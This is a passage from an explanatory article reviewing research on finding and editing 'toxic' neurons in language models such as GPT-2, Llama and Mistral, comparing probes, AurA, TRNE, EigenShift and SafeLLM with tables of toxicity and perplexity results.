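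This second set also helps test whether any large disturbance would make GPT-2 less toxic simply by making it write worse. The random harmless neurons raised perplexity more than half as much as the polite ones (2.1 points against 3.6) but reduced toxicity only about a fifth as much, so the meaning of the word lists seems to matter. Several random draws from the same layers as the polite neurons would give stronger evidence, because a single draw of ten could be unusually weak.

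### Less toxic output without changing a toxic neuron

The output became less toxic even though none of the edited neurons promoted insults. The weights that make obscenities more likely remained in the model, and for any given text, every neuron below layer 14 had the same activation as before.

Amplifying polite neurons could have reduced toxicity in two ways. First, probabilities sum to 1 after softmax, so raising the probability of "thank" lowers that of every other word, including insults. This effect is weak when polite words make no sense in the context. Suppose an insult has a probability of 40% and all polite words together have 1%. If the polite words become 20 times as likely before normalisation, the insult still has a probability of 34%. Second, later layers receive a residual stream that looks more like that of polite text, which changes their attention and feed-forward outputs.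 The large fall in threats suggests that this second effect matters, but the experiment didn't measure the two separately.

The result is therefore good evidence that neurons chosen by their word lists can control what a model writes. It is little evidence of where the model stores toxic associations, because an intervention can reduce toxic text without acting on the place where they are stored. Geva and colleagues make a similar point in their ethics statement, where they write that the method changes only how strongly the information shows in the output and leaves it intact in the model. They also warn that the method makes toxic text less likely without eliminating it, and that people could use the same approach for abuse, presumably by amplifying other neurons.

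### Finding toxic neurons with a probe

To find neurons that promote toxic text, Lee and colleagues first trained a toxicity probe on 561,808 labeled online comments published by Jigsaw, keeping a tenth of them for validation. For each comment, they averaged the last layer's residual stream over all the tokens. The probe multiplies this average by a learned vector W and converts the result into a probability that the comment is toxic. Training adjusts W until toxic comments tend to get high probabilities and other comments low ones.

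The probe classified 94% of the validation comments correctly. How good this result is depends on the share of toxic comments in the data. If one in ten were toxic, a program that labeled every comment harmless would be right 90% of the time.

In GPT-2 medium, W has 1,024 entries, the same number as a value vector, so the two can be compared directly. Lee and colleagues ranked all the value vectors in the model by their cosine similarity with W:

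cos(v_i, W) = v_i·W / (‖v_i‖ ‖W‖)

The cosine similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. When a neuron fires with activation m_i, it changes the dot product of the residual stream with W by m_i v_i·W. A neuron with high cosine similarity and a positive activation therefore pushes the stream towards the side that the probe classifies as toxic. By this test, a neuron is toxic if its value vector points in roughly the same direction as the probe.

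The probe learned to recognise toxic comments that the model was reading, and a direction that helps with reading need not affect writing. In GPT-2 it apparently does, because vocabulary projection of W itself gives a list of obscenities. The top neurons have similar lists:

| Layer | Neuron | Tokens near the top of the list |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 770 | sh\*t, a\*\*, cr\*p, f\*ck, garbage, trash |
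| 12 | 771 | delusional, hypocritical, arrogant, nonsense |
| 18 | 2669 | degener, whining, idiots, stupid, smug |
| 13 | 668 | losers, filthy, disgr, feces, apes |
| 16 | 255 | disgrace, shameful, coward, unacceptable |
| 12 | 882 | f\*ck, sh\*t, p\*ss, hilar, stupidity |
| 19 | 1438 | sexual slang, orgasm, missionary |

The probe picked out a broader category than obscenity. Neurons 771 and 255 promote words of contempt and moral condemnation, none of which would be on a list of banned words. Suppressing such neurons could affect more than abuse, since a book reviewer may need "nonsense" and a newspaper may need "disgrace". Fragments such as "degener" and "disgr" are further examples of words that the tokeniser has split.

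Some neurons will always rank closest to the probe, so the search will return "toxic" neurons in any model. Yang and colleagues repeated it in GPT-2 medium and three newer models, taking the 256 neurons closest to the probe in each. They then used GPT-4o to check whether any of each neuron's top ten tokens was toxic.

| Model | Accuracy of the probe | Neurons with a toxic word among their top ten |
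|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 95.6% | 59 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92.6% | 7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 96.1% | 3 |
| Mistral-7B | 91.0% | 14 |

Even in GPT-2, most of the 256 neurons fail the word-list test, and in the newer models nearly all of them do. The two tests agree well for the few neurons at the top of GPT-2's ranking and poorly below that. One reason may be that a neuron can support toxic text without promoting toxic words, for example by making second-person accusations more likely. Another may be that the cosine similarities become too small to mean much. For the newer models, the label "toxic neuron" is somewhat doubtful when cosine similarity is the only evidence for it.

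The search can also miss neurons at the other end of the ranking. Yang and colleagues reversed the sign of the value vector that points most directly away from the probe in Gemma-2-2B, and found several obscenities at the bottom of its original word list. The neuron would promote these words whenever its activation is negative, like the Qwen3 neuron described earlier. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of the value vector and how often the neuron fires. Other researchers instead choose neurons by their firing on toxic text.

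### Separating kinds of toxicity

The lists in GPT-2 suggest several kinds of toxic language, such as swearing, contempt and sexual slang. Lee and colleagues tried to separate them with singular value decomposition, a standard method for finding the main directions in a set of vectors. They stacked the 128 value vectors closest to the probe into a matrix with 128 rows and 1,024 columns. The first direction u is the vector of length 1 for which

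Σ_i (v_i·u)²

is largest, so it captures as much as one direction can of what the 128 vectors have in common. The second direction captures as much as possible of the rest while staying at right angles to the first, and so on. Unlike the value vectors, these directions do not belong to any neuron. They are mixtures of all 128.

When projected onto the vocabulary, the first direction gave swear words and "losers", the second gave terms such as "sexually", "intercourse" and "nude", and the third gave words for women's bodies along with "girlfriends". Lee and colleagues remark on how gendered the third list is and attribute this to the dataset and the model. They got similar results with numbers of vectors other than 128.

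When Yang and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2 medium, the first direction again promoted strong swear words and the third again promoted sexual words about women, but the second promoted mild insults such as "stupid" and "idiots". The number and order of the directions thus depend partly on the details of the probe. This is unsurprising because the method requires the directions to be at right angles to each other, and mild insults and sexual slang may not be at right angles inside a model.

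Yang and colleagues also found that 74.7% of value vectors point towards toxicity along at least one of the three directions and away from it along another. They took this as a reason not to group neurons by several directions at once. But three signs chosen by independent coin tosses would disagree 75% of the time. We would therefore expect this figure if the typical neuron had nothing to do with these directions, so it doesn't count against the directions themselves.

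### Subtracting one vector

To check that these vectors matter for what GPT-2 writes, Lee and colleagues subtracted them while the model was generating text. At the last layer, they replaced the residual stream x with

x − αW

where W is the chosen vector and α is a number that sets the strength. They tried three vectors: the probe, the value vector of neuron 770 in layer 19, and the first direction from the decomposition. Perspective scored the output on 1,199 challenge prompts.

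Subtracting a toxic vector has no effect if α is too small and makes the text incoherent if α is too large. Lee and colleagues had also fine-tuned a copy of GPT-2 with DPO to avoid toxic text, which raised its perplexity from 21.7 to 23.34. They chose α for each vector so that perplexity rose to about the same level. This makes comparing the methods' toxicity scores fairer than the earlier comparison between the polite neurons and self-debiasing.

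They did the same with Llama 2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, and found neurons with lists much like those in GPT-2. Many entries, however, are fragments such as "bast", "dou" and "lub", because Llama 2 splits more of these words. The Llama 2 vector in the table comes from neuron 5447 in layer 19.

| Vector subtracted | GPT-2: mean toxicity | GPT-2: perplexity | Llama 2: mean toxicity | Llama 2: perplexity |
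|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.453 | 21.7 | 0.359 | 6.10 |
| Toxicity probe | 0.245 | 23.56 | 0.256 | 6.52 |
| Value vector of one toxic neuron | 0.305 | 23.30 | 0.171 | 6.52 |
| First direction from the decomposition | 0.268 | 23.48 | 0.246 | 6.50 |
| None, after DPO | 0.208 | 23.34 | 0.138 | 6.59 |

Subtracting any of the three vectors reduced toxicity in both models. In GPT-2, the probe reduced it by 46% and the single neuron's vector by 33%. In Llama 2, the neuron's vector did better, reducing toxicity by 52% compared with 29% for the probe. Lee and colleagues don't explain the reversal, and two models are too few to say which kind of vector is generally best. DPO did better than any subtraction in both models, though it barely changes the toxic value vectors.

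These figures are mean scores, so they can't be set beside the 30.8% that the polite neurons achieved, which is a share of continuations.

As a second check for damage, Lee and colleagues had the models continue 2,000 sentences from Wikipedia and compared the results with the real continuations. They used a measure called F1, which combines the share of generated tokens that occur in the real text (precision, P) with the share of real tokens that occur in the generated text (recall, R):

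F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For GPT-2, F1 stayed at 0.192 or 0.193 after every subtraction. This is limited evidence that the subtractions did no harm, because the unedited model's score of 0.193 means that its output already had little in common with the real text, and much of the overlap probably came from words such as "the".

### What happens to individual words

Lee and colleagues gave examples of GPT-2's continuations before and after subtracting the vector of neuron 770. For the prompt "You are such a piece of", an obscenity ranked first in the unedited model. After the subtraction, "work" ranked first and the obscenity second, and the continuation was about a job. For the prompt "Holy", the obscenity dropped out of the top five and "Cow" ranked first.

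The improvement was less convincing for the prompt "So I'm starting to think she's full of", which the edited model continued with "it". This is the same accusation in milder words, but an automatic classifier would probably rate it much less toxic, because such classifiers rely heavily on swear words, as Gehman and colleagues point out. The experiment is also somewhat circular, because the probe was trained on comments that Jigsaw had labelled, and Jigsaw's own classifier then scored the results. Some of the measured reduction may therefore be a change in wording that Jigsaw's classifiers are especially sensitive to.

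The mathematics points the same way. After the last layer, the model only has to normalise the stream and multiply it by E. If one ignores the normalisation, subtracting αW changes the score of every word from e_w·x to

e_w·x − α e_w·W

The penalty α e_w·W depends on the word but not on the context, so the subtraction acts almost like a soft word filter that gives each word in the vocabulary its own penalty instead of banning words outright. A word with a penalty of 3 becomes about one-twentieth as likely before normalisation, and a word with a negative penalty becomes more likely.

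Gehman and colleagues tried something similar in 2020. They learned from labelled documents how strongly each token is associated with toxicity and used this to favour the non-toxic ones. In the smallest GPT-2, this reduced expected maximum toxicity on toxic prompts only from 0.75 to 0.70. The result suggests that penalising words doesn't always work well, though the different measures rule out a direct comparison. One clear advantage of taking the penalties from the model's own weights is that the list extends to words such as "coward" and "delusional". Changing the first word also affects everything that follows, because the model predicts each word from the ones before it, so abuse is less likely after "You are such a piece of work" than after the obscenity.

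### The cost in newer models

Yang and colleagues repeated the subtraction with a probe for each of their four models. They scored the output with Detoxify and chose α with the aim of preserving the quality of the text. They published perplexity as a logarithm, which makes the damage look small. Converted back to ordinary perplexity, their results are:

| Model | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
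|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.310 | 22 | 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.335 | 7.0 | 15 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.260 | 100 | 250 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.350 | 5.8 | 9.3 |

Toxicity also fell in newer models and when measured with a different scorer. GPT-2's performance again worsened only modestly, but Llama-3.1-8B's perplexity more than doubled and its F1 dropped from 0.225 to 0.187. Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by 60%. Gemma's starting perplexity of 100 is oddly high for a 2024 model, so its figures may reflect a problem with the measurement.

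Raising α from 2 to 3 in Llama-3.1-8B lowered toxicity further, to 0.267, but raised perplexity to 34. DPO also raised the model's perplexity in the same tests, to about 15, and reduced toxicity more, to 0.241. Still, the GPT-2 figures understate how much subtracting toxicity raises perplexity in a current model.

Yang and colleagues used an α of 30 for GPT-2 and 2 for Llama-3.1-8B. The right value depends on the length of the probe vector and the size of the numbers in the residual stream, so anyone applying the method to another model has to search for α again.

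### Subtracting a vector and switching off its neuron

Subtracting a value vector is different from switching off the neuron it comes from, so the result for neuron 770 doesn't show that this one neuron causes a third of GPT-2's toxicity.

Switching off neuron 770 removes only its own contribution, m v, which depends on the text. The subtraction removes α v at every token, whether or not the neuron has fired. The toy model with three words from the first section makes the difference visible. The table gives the probability of "trash" for three activations of the neuron that promotes it:

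| Activation of the neuron | No change | Neuron switched off | Value vector subtracted once (α = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81% | 26% | 55% |
| 0 | 26% | 26% | 9% |
| −0.5 | 16% | 26% | 5% |

When the neuron is strongly active, switching it off has a larger effect than the subtraction. When its activation is zero, switching it off does nothing, but the subtraction still cuts the probability of the insult by about two-thirds. When the activation is negative, the two interventions have opposite effects.

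The last two rows show the common case in GPT-2. Yang and colleagues averaged the activations of the 100 neurons closest to the probe over the challenge prompts and found that most were weakly negative. Switching off one of these neurons would therefore, on average, remove a slight push away from toxic words. The averages could hide occasional strong firing, perhaps just before an obscenity. But they show that subtracting a large multiple of the value vector at every token removes much more than such a neuron usually adds.

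The two interventions also act at different points in the model. Neuron 770 adds its output to the residual stream in layer 19, and the remaining layers can process that output. The subtraction takes place at the last layer, after nearly all of that processing, and would lower the scores of the same obscenities even if attention or other neurons had promoted them. To measure how much neuron 770 itself contributes, we would have to change only its activation in layer 19.

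## Damping the neurons that fire on toxic text

Word lists and probe similarity are both ways to classify a neuron by its value vector, which is its output side. Some researchers instead count a neuron as toxic if its activation tends to be higher on toxic text than on harmless text, whatever words its value vector promotes.

Much of this work builds on AurA, a method that Suau, Delobelle and colleagues introduced in *Whispering Experts* (2024). Two years earlier, Suau and two co-workers had looked for "expert" neurons that respond to a given concept. Fixing these neurons at their typical level for the concept made a model write about it. Setting them to zero did not seem to remove the concept, but the researchers published no measurements of this. AurA came from revisiting that failure.

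### How AurA scores a neuron

Suau and colleagues ran 500 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments from a Jigsaw dataset through each model. They then did the following for every neuron:

1. Record the neuron's response to each token before the non-linear function f, and keep the highest value in each comment.
2. Treat this peak as a toxicity score for the comment, and measure how well it separates the toxic comments from the others.
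3. Turn the result into a damping factor between 0 and 1, and multiply the neuron's response by it from then on.

The measure in the second step is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. For every possible cut-off, the curve shows the share of toxic comments and the share of harmless comments that score above it. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Suppose a neuron peaks at 3.1 and 1.2 on two toxic comments, and at 0.4, 0.9, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 on five harmless ones. Pairing each toxic comment with each harmless one gives ten pairs. The toxic comment at 3.1 scores higher in all five of its pairs and the one at 1.2 in three, so the AUROC is 8/10, or 0.8. A neuron unrelated to toxicity would have an AUROC of about 0.5.

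If A_i is the AUROC of neuron i, its damping factor is

α_i = 1 − 2(A_i − 0.5) when A_i is above 0.5, and α_i = 1 otherwise

For the neuron with an AUROC of 0.8, this gives a factor of 1 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.4. A perfect detector would get a factor of 0, which silences it, and a neuron with an AUROC of 0.55 would get 0.9. The formula has no settings to tune. A developer can make the change permanent by multiplying the neuron's key vector and bias by α_i, so the edited model runs as fast as the original.

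AurA damps a neuron's response before the non-linear function, so the effect of a given factor on the neuron's output depends on the response. With a factor of 0.4 in a GeLU model, a response of 2 becomes 0.8, and the activation falls from 1.95 to 0.63, or 32% of its former size. A response of −2 becomes −0.8, and the activation moves from −0.05 to −0.17. AurA can therefore make a neuron subtract slightly more of its value vector on tokens where it would otherwise be nearly inactive.

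The cut-off at 0.5 selects many irrelevant neurons by chance. With 500 toxic and 2,000 harmless comments, an irrelevant neuron's AUROC would typically fall within about 0.014 of 0.5, and half of all such neurons would score above 0.5. This has little effect in AurA because it barely dampens them (a neuron with an AUROC of 0.514 has its output multiplied by 0.97).

Gated layers raise a different problem. Flipping the signs of both u_i and v_i leaves a gated neuron's output unchanged, but it changes the peak of u_i·x. Two neurons that do the same thing can therefore get different scores, and AurA may damp one but not the other.

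Suau and colleagues also use "neuron" in a broader sense than the one used so far. They scored the outputs of all linear layers outside attention. Taken literally, this includes the outputs of the second feed-forward matrix, which are entries of the vector the layer adds to the residual stream.

### Toxicity and perplexity after damping

The main test used 5,000 random prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, with 25 continuations each. An open classifier based on the language model RoBERTa scored the continuations in place of Perspective. Most of these prompts are milder than those in the challenge set, so the figures can't be compared with those for the polite neurons or the subtracted vectors.

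Suau and colleagues compared AurA with setting the highest-scoring neurons to zero. For each model, they tuned the number of zeroed neurons to minimize toxicity while keeping the increase in perplexity on Wikipedia text below 2 points.

| Model | Toxicity: unedited | Toxicity: zeroing | Toxicity: AurA | Perplexity: unedited | Perplexity: zeroing | Perplexity: AurA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.289 | 29.07 | 28.90 | 28.11 |
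| Falcon-7B | 0.382 | 0.346 | 0.180 | 9.00 | 8.99 | 9.52 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.395 | 0.389 | 0.243 | 7.39 | 7.38 | 7.63 |
| MPT-7B | 0.333 | 0.290 | 0.187 | 5.98 | 6.04 | 6.32 |
| MPT-30B | 0.392 | 0.341 | 0.240 | 5.72 | 5.78 | 5.98 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.379 | 0.131 | 0.218 | 5.98 | 7.92 | 7.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.380 | 0.103 | 0.173 | 6.24 | 6.78 | 6.96 |

AurA reduced toxicity in all seven models, by 24% (GPT-2 XL) to 54% (Mistral-7B). Perplexity usually rose only slightly, though Llama 2's rose by a third. Human annotators also judged the continuations about half as toxic as before, on average, so the result doesn't depend entirely on the classifier.

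Zeroing achieved little in the first five models. In Llama 2 and Mistral-7B it removed considerably more toxicity than AurA, with a smaller increase in perplexity in Mistral-7B. But it lowered Llama 2's average on five tests of common sense and knowledge from 53.1% to 48.9%, while AurA left it at 52.9%. Suau and colleagues point out that Mistral has gated SwiGLU layers, which Llama 2 also has, and leave the explanation to future work. Most current models have such layers, so AurA's advantage over zeroing may not carry over to them.

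Experiments on MPT-7B show why the gradual formula matters. Setting every neuron with an AUROC above 0.5 to zero pushed perplexity above 1,000, and so did multiplying all of them by one constant. Halving only a certain number of the top neurons cut toxicity more than AurA did (by a factor of 2.3, against 1.8), but it also raised perplexity more (by 0.92, against 0.34). That method required a search for both the number of neurons and the multiplier of 0.5, which someone would have to repeat for each new model.

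As a control in the same experiments, Suau and colleagues damped randomly chosen neurons in five separate runs. Perplexity got worse, but toxicity hardly changed. Five runs are better evidence than the single random draw in the experiment with polite neurons. They show that the neurons AurA selects matter as a group, but not what any one of them does.

AurA also works alongside instructions. In the instruction-tuned model Falcon-7B-instruct, instructions to be harmless reduced toxicity by a factor of 1.28 on average, and adding AurA raised the factor to 2.35. AurA also halved toxicity on average when the instructions were to produce toxic text. It failed against a few instructions to be unethical and foolish, perhaps because the Jigsaw comments, the labelled examples it uses to find neurons, contain little text of that kind.

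### The same formula for models that read images

Vision-language models answer questions about pictures by converting each image into vectors and passing these through the same layers as the text tokens. *SGM* (Wang, MaungMaung and Echizen, 2025) applied AurA's formula to four such models, using each neuron's peak activation across both image and text tokens.

The calibration data consist of 2,163 pairs. Each pair has an image with a toxic response, which one of three vision-language models wrote on request, and a harmless version of that response, which GPT-4 rewrote. The two versions differ mainly in tone, so a neuron that responds to the subject of the image should respond about equally to both.

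On 313 test examples from MM-SafetyBench, SGM reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers that were harmful from 45.0% to 4.5%. GPT-4 helped judge the answers, and three human annotators who rated them separately found 48% and 5%. A rival method, ECSO, replaces the image with a written caption when the first answer looks unsafe. It left about 14% of answers harmful and refused 40.7% of requests, whereas SGM refused 0.2%.

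SGM slightly lowered LLaVA's score on MM-Vet, a test of general ability with images, from 25.1 to 23.4, and its answers took 5% longer. ShareGPT4V-7B's score rose from 32.8 to 33.0. SGM applies the factors while the model runs, so a developer can switch it off.

Wang and colleagues also tried damping factors computed from text alone. These reduced harmful answers just as much, to 6%, but 161 of the 313 answers were shorter than 50 tokens, compared with 3 for SGM. The model kept only 78.7% of its MM-Vet score, compared with 92.9% with factors from image data. So the neurons that respond to toxic text appear to matter for toxic answers about pictures too, but the right amount of damping depends on the kind of input.

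The test prompts explicitly asked for profane and aggressive descriptions, so the fall from 45.0% to 4.5% is a fall in how often the model complied with requests for abuse. The experiment did not measure how often the model becomes abusive unprompted. Wang and colleagues also used prompts of the same kind, with different images, to produce the toxic half of their calibration data.

### Average differences and a rank-one edit

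AUROC depends only on the order of the peaks. A simpler option is to compare a component's average activation on toxic and neutral text. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, Beniwal and Singh (2026) based two methods on these averages and tested them on five models with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

The first, Meow2X, averages each layer's output over toxic prompts and over neutral ones, then sums the absolute differences between the two averages. It picks the layers with the largest totals and multiplies their whole outputs by a factor below 1. It labels the 10% of entries with the largest differences "toxic neurons", but uses them only to decide how strongly to scale each layer, so it doesn't edit individual neurons. Raw differences also favour components with large, variable values. A neuron that averages 10 on toxic text and 9 on neutral text adds more to the total than one that averages 0.5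 and 0, even if the first fluctuates too much to distinguish the two kinds of text.

Beniwal and Singh report an average toxicity reduction of 25%. The effect on the models is hard to judge. The perplexity of Llama-3.2-3B rose from 13 to 135 in one setting and from 14 to 139 in another. But the perplexity of unedited Gemma-2-2B on a single dataset varied between 7.65 and 32.46 from run to run, so most of the smaller changes mean little.

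The second method, TRNE, permanently changes the weights. It first uses a gradient to choose layers. The gradient measures how much a small change at a given point in the network would alter the entropy of the next-token prediction, which is how evenly the model spreads its probability over the vocabulary. TRNE selects the layers where this gradient is much larger for toxic sentences than for neutral paraphrases of them. These layers vary from model to model, as the later section on layers discusses.

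In each chosen feed-forward layer, TRNE records all the neurons' activations at the last token. Call their average over toxic sentences μ_T, their average over neutral paraphrases μ_N, and the difference δ = μ_T − μ_N. If W is the second feed-forward matrix, whose columns are the value vectors, then Wδ is the average difference in the layer's output. The edit is

W_new = W − s (Wδ) μ_Tᵀ / ‖μ_T‖²

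where s sets the strength. (This leaves out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero and a cap on the size of the change.) It is a rank-one edit because the matrix being subtracted is the product of one column and one row. For a single neuron, it means

v_i,new = v_i − s (μ_T,i / ‖μ_T‖²) Wδ

so every value vector in the layer loses some of the same direction, in proportion to how active its neuron usually is on toxic text. With s = 1, if the activations equal μ_T exactly, the new output is Wμ_T − W(μ_T − μ_N) = Wμ_N. The layer then responds to typical toxic text as it used to respond to typical neutral text. At higher strengths, the edit overshoots.

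Beniwal and Singh argue that neutral text passes through unchanged because its activations are at right angles to μ_T, but that seems unlikely. The toxic and neutral sentences are paraphrases that share most of their content, and many neurons have a similar average activation on any text, so μ_N probably points in nearly the same direction as μ_T. If so, the edit shifts the output for neutral text almost as much as for toxic text.

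This would help to explain why TRNE is fragile. The table shows the share of outputs that PolyGuard, an automatic safety classifier, labelled unsafe:

| Model | Layers edited | Strength | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5 | 2 | 28.2% | 24.8% | 29.9 | 30.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5 | 5 | 37.8% | 32.2% | 22.2 | 24.8 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 10 | 2 | 44.6% | 29.8% | 17.6 | 19.5 |
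| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 10 | 5 | 44.8% | 38.2% | 18.2 | 35.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10 | 20 | 39.8% | 0.0% | 22.2 | 9,297 |

The TinyLlama result is respectable. Gemma's improvement of 3.4 points is less convincing, since the two "before" figures for unedited Llama-3.2-3B differ by 2 points. In the last row, the model gets a perfect toxicity score but no longer writes language. The same settings raised Gemma's perplexity to 1,745 and made its output 21 points more toxic according to PolyGuard.

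A second classifier, Llama Guard, labelled at most 4.4% of outputs from the unedited models in the table as unsafe. According to Beniwal and Singh, PolyGuard also penalises refusals and evasive answers, so some of the change in the table may be unrelated to toxic language. They leave a comparison with AurA to future work.

### Neurons that detect and neurons that write

AurA, SGM and TRNE all choose their targets by what happens inside a model as it processes existing text. A neuron that fires on an insult does not necessarily help produce one. It might pass on information to later layers that the speaker is angry, which the model needs to calm an argument, summarise a complaint or moderate a forum.

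In *Redefining Experts*, Shaik, Mazhar and colleagues (2025) make this their main objection to AurA. They distinguish experts that detect toxicity from experts that generate it, and argue that damping both kinds together harms the model's understanding of language. AurA cannot separate them because it scores each neuron from its input side, without using the value vector.

The two kinds of neuron should fire at different times. A language model predicts the next token at every position, even when it is only processing existing text. A neuron that makes an insult more likely must be active at the token before it, while a neuron that recognises the insult can fire only once the insult has appeared. AurA discards this timing because it keeps only each neuron's peak activation over the whole comment.

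The evidence is mixed on the role of the neurons AurA damps. After the edit, perplexity on toxic Jigsaw comments rose by a median of 193 points, far more than on harmless text. The model might have become less inclined to produce such comments or worse at understanding them. The results by prompt type are a little more informative. In Falcon-7B, toxicity fell from 0.737 to 0.522 on toxic prompts and from 0.286 to 0.087 on non-toxic ones. The absolute reductions are similar, but the proportional reduction is much larger on non-toxic prompts. If AurA worked mainly by stopping the model from noticing abusive prompts, it should help most on those prompts, so the results suggest that at least some of the damped neurons help produce toxic text.

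Shaik and colleagues also question whether AurA's neurons are good detectors. In Llama-3.1, 18.6% of neurons had an AUROC above 0.5, but only 7.1% were above 0.55. For Mistral, the shares were 23.0% and 9.5%. They conclude that single neurons are unreliable and that classifiers using a whole layer do better, with an average AUROC of 0.63 on English comments against 0.55 for single neurons. But 0.63 is weak next to the linear probes that Yang and colleagues trained, which classified at least 91% of comments correctly, so the comparison reflects these particular classifiers more than layers and neurons in general. AurA also scales its damping to the score, so neurons just above 0.5 are a smaller problem for it than Shaik and colleagues imply.

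Their own method, EigenShift, looks at the moment of writing. They let the model generate text, used a classifier to mark the toxic tokens, and took the final residual stream just before each one. They then split the output matrix E into directions by singular value decomposition, found the directions along which these states differed most from those before harmless tokens, and weakened them. They compared this with their own run of AurA:

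| Model | Toxicity: unedited | Toxicity: AurA | Toxicity: EigenShift | Perplexity: unedited | Perplexity: AurA | Perplexity: EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 11.1% | 3.6% | 4.7% | 6.23 | 19.3 | 9.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.9% | 6.8% | 4.7% | 6.26 | 8.26 | 9.89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8.8% | 8.1% | 8.0% | 22.14 | 20.64 | 21.97 |
| MPT-7B | 11.1% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 6.80 | 7.66 | 6.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 9.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% | 8.99 | 10.29 | 9.33 |

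MPT-7B was the only model in which EigenShift did better than AurA on both toxicity and perplexity. In Mistral-7B it removed more toxicity but raised perplexity more, and in Llama 2 and Falcon-7B it removed less toxicity but raised perplexity less. The largest difference, in Llama 2, depends on a perplexity of 19.3 after AurA, but Suau and colleagues had measured 7.96. The two groups used their own Wikipedia samples, but the perplexities they measured before editing (6.23 and 5.98) are too close for that to explain the gap. The Llama 2 result is weak evidence against AurA until someone explains the gap.

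The comparison also doesn't show whether detecting and writing are separate functions, because EigenShift differs from AurA in more than timing. It also acts on directions instead of neurons, and only at the last step of the model. A better experiment would keep AurA's formula but compute the AUROC from activations just before toxic and harmless words.

### Tracing a harmful word back to its source

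SafeLLM, a method by Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), begins with a harmful answer that the model has actually written. A combination of an external classifier and the model's own judgment first decides whether the answer is harmful. For each token w in it, SafeLLM then computes

m_i v_i·e_w

which is the exponent from the first section, the amount that neuron i directly adds to the token's score. This test uses both sides of the neuron. An insulting value vector counts for nothing if the neuron is silent, and so does strong firing if the value vector doesn't promote the word.

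SafeLLM weights these neuron contributions by the logarithm of the token's probability and selects the token with the highest result as its target. Because a log-probability is never positive, the published formula, taken literally, would favour the tokens that the neurons promoted least, so the program presumably reverses the sign. To choose which layers to edit, SafeLLM removes the feed-forward output of one layer at a time and picks the layers whose removal most reduces the target's probability.

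In each chosen layer, SafeLLM changes the second matrix W by

Δ = R Kᵀ (K Kᵀ + λ K_c K_cᵀ)⁻¹, with R = V − W K

Here K holds the layer's activations for the harmful token, V holds the outputs the layer should give for them, and K_c holds the activations on harmless text. R is the gap between the desired and current outputs. Without the λ term, Δ would close this gap as well as possible. The λ term penalises changes to the outputs for harmless text, and a larger λ protects them more. TRNE has no such term, which may be one reason SafeLLM does less damage.

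Li and colleagues tested the method against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. The table gives the share of successful attacks on questions from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests:

| Model | Attacks: unedited | Attacks: DPO | Attacks: SafeLLM | Harmless-text perplexity: unedited | Harmless-text perplexity: DPO | Harmless-text perplexity: SafeLLM |
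|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 79.7% | 21.9% | 6.2% | 15.4 | 18.2 | 16.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 84.1% | 24.5% | 7.9% | 16.2 | 19.1 | 17.3 |
| GPT-J-6B | 90.0% | 14.5% | 6.8% | 15.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |

SafeLLM stopped more attacks than DPO in all three models and raised perplexity by only 6–9%. However, Llama-2-7B-Chat's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 93.6% to 89.1%. The attacks were mostly requests for help with crimes and weapons, so the table doesn't show how well SafeLLM would work on slurs and insults. Polite instructions for making a bomb count as a failure here, but a toxicity classifier would give them a low score.

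The edit strongly suppresses harmful answers, but Li and colleagues' figures suggest that it does not cause the irreversible forgetting they describe. After the edit, Llama-2-7B-Chat had a perplexity of about 20 million on harmful answers. A model that had forgotten everything and guessed evenly among Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000. Because its perplexity is hundreds of times higher, the edited model must assign the harmful words less probability than uniform guessing would, which means that something in it still distinguishes them from other words. Suppression may be easier to undo than forgetting.

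### Would the tests pick the same neurons?

Researchers can classify a neuron as toxic by its word list, its similarity to a probe, its firing on toxic text or its contribution to a harmful word. The results so far suggest that the choice of test matters, because the four often find different neurons.

Word lists and probes both use a neuron's value vector, but Yang and colleagues found that they mostly disagree in newer models. Whether a neuron fires depends on its input side, so there is even less reason to expect the neurons that fire on toxic text to match those picked by either method.

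The evidence on whether neurons with toxic word lists fire on toxic text is indirect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a real but loose link between a neuron's word list and the sentences that activate it, and they studied neurons in general, not toxic ones. AurA's test uses a neuron's peak activation in each comment, so a neuron that is quiet on average can still pass if it fires strongly at a single word. The slightly negative average activations of most neurons near the probe in GPT-2 medium therefore don't show that those neurons would fail the test.

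The main experiments on AurA, SGM and TRNE don't compare the selected neurons with those that a probe or a word list would find. Such a comparison would have to allow for chance overlap. AurA selects neurons with an AUROC above 0.5, which includes 18.6% of those in Llama-3.1, so about 48 of any 256 neurons picked by a probe would qualify even if the two methods were unrelated. A fairer comparison would take equally long lists from the top of each ranking. It would also help distinguish neurons that write toxic text from those that only detect it, since a neuron that fires on toxic comments and whose word list contains insults is much more likely to be a writer than one that only fires.

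## Why silencing toxic neurons removes only part of the toxicity

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) made GPT-2 medium much less toxic, yet left the neurons that promote insults almost unchanged. In experiments on several models, silencing such neurons by hand has reduced toxicity far less than DPO does, which suggests that quieting them explains only part of DPO's effect.

### What DPO changes in GPT-2

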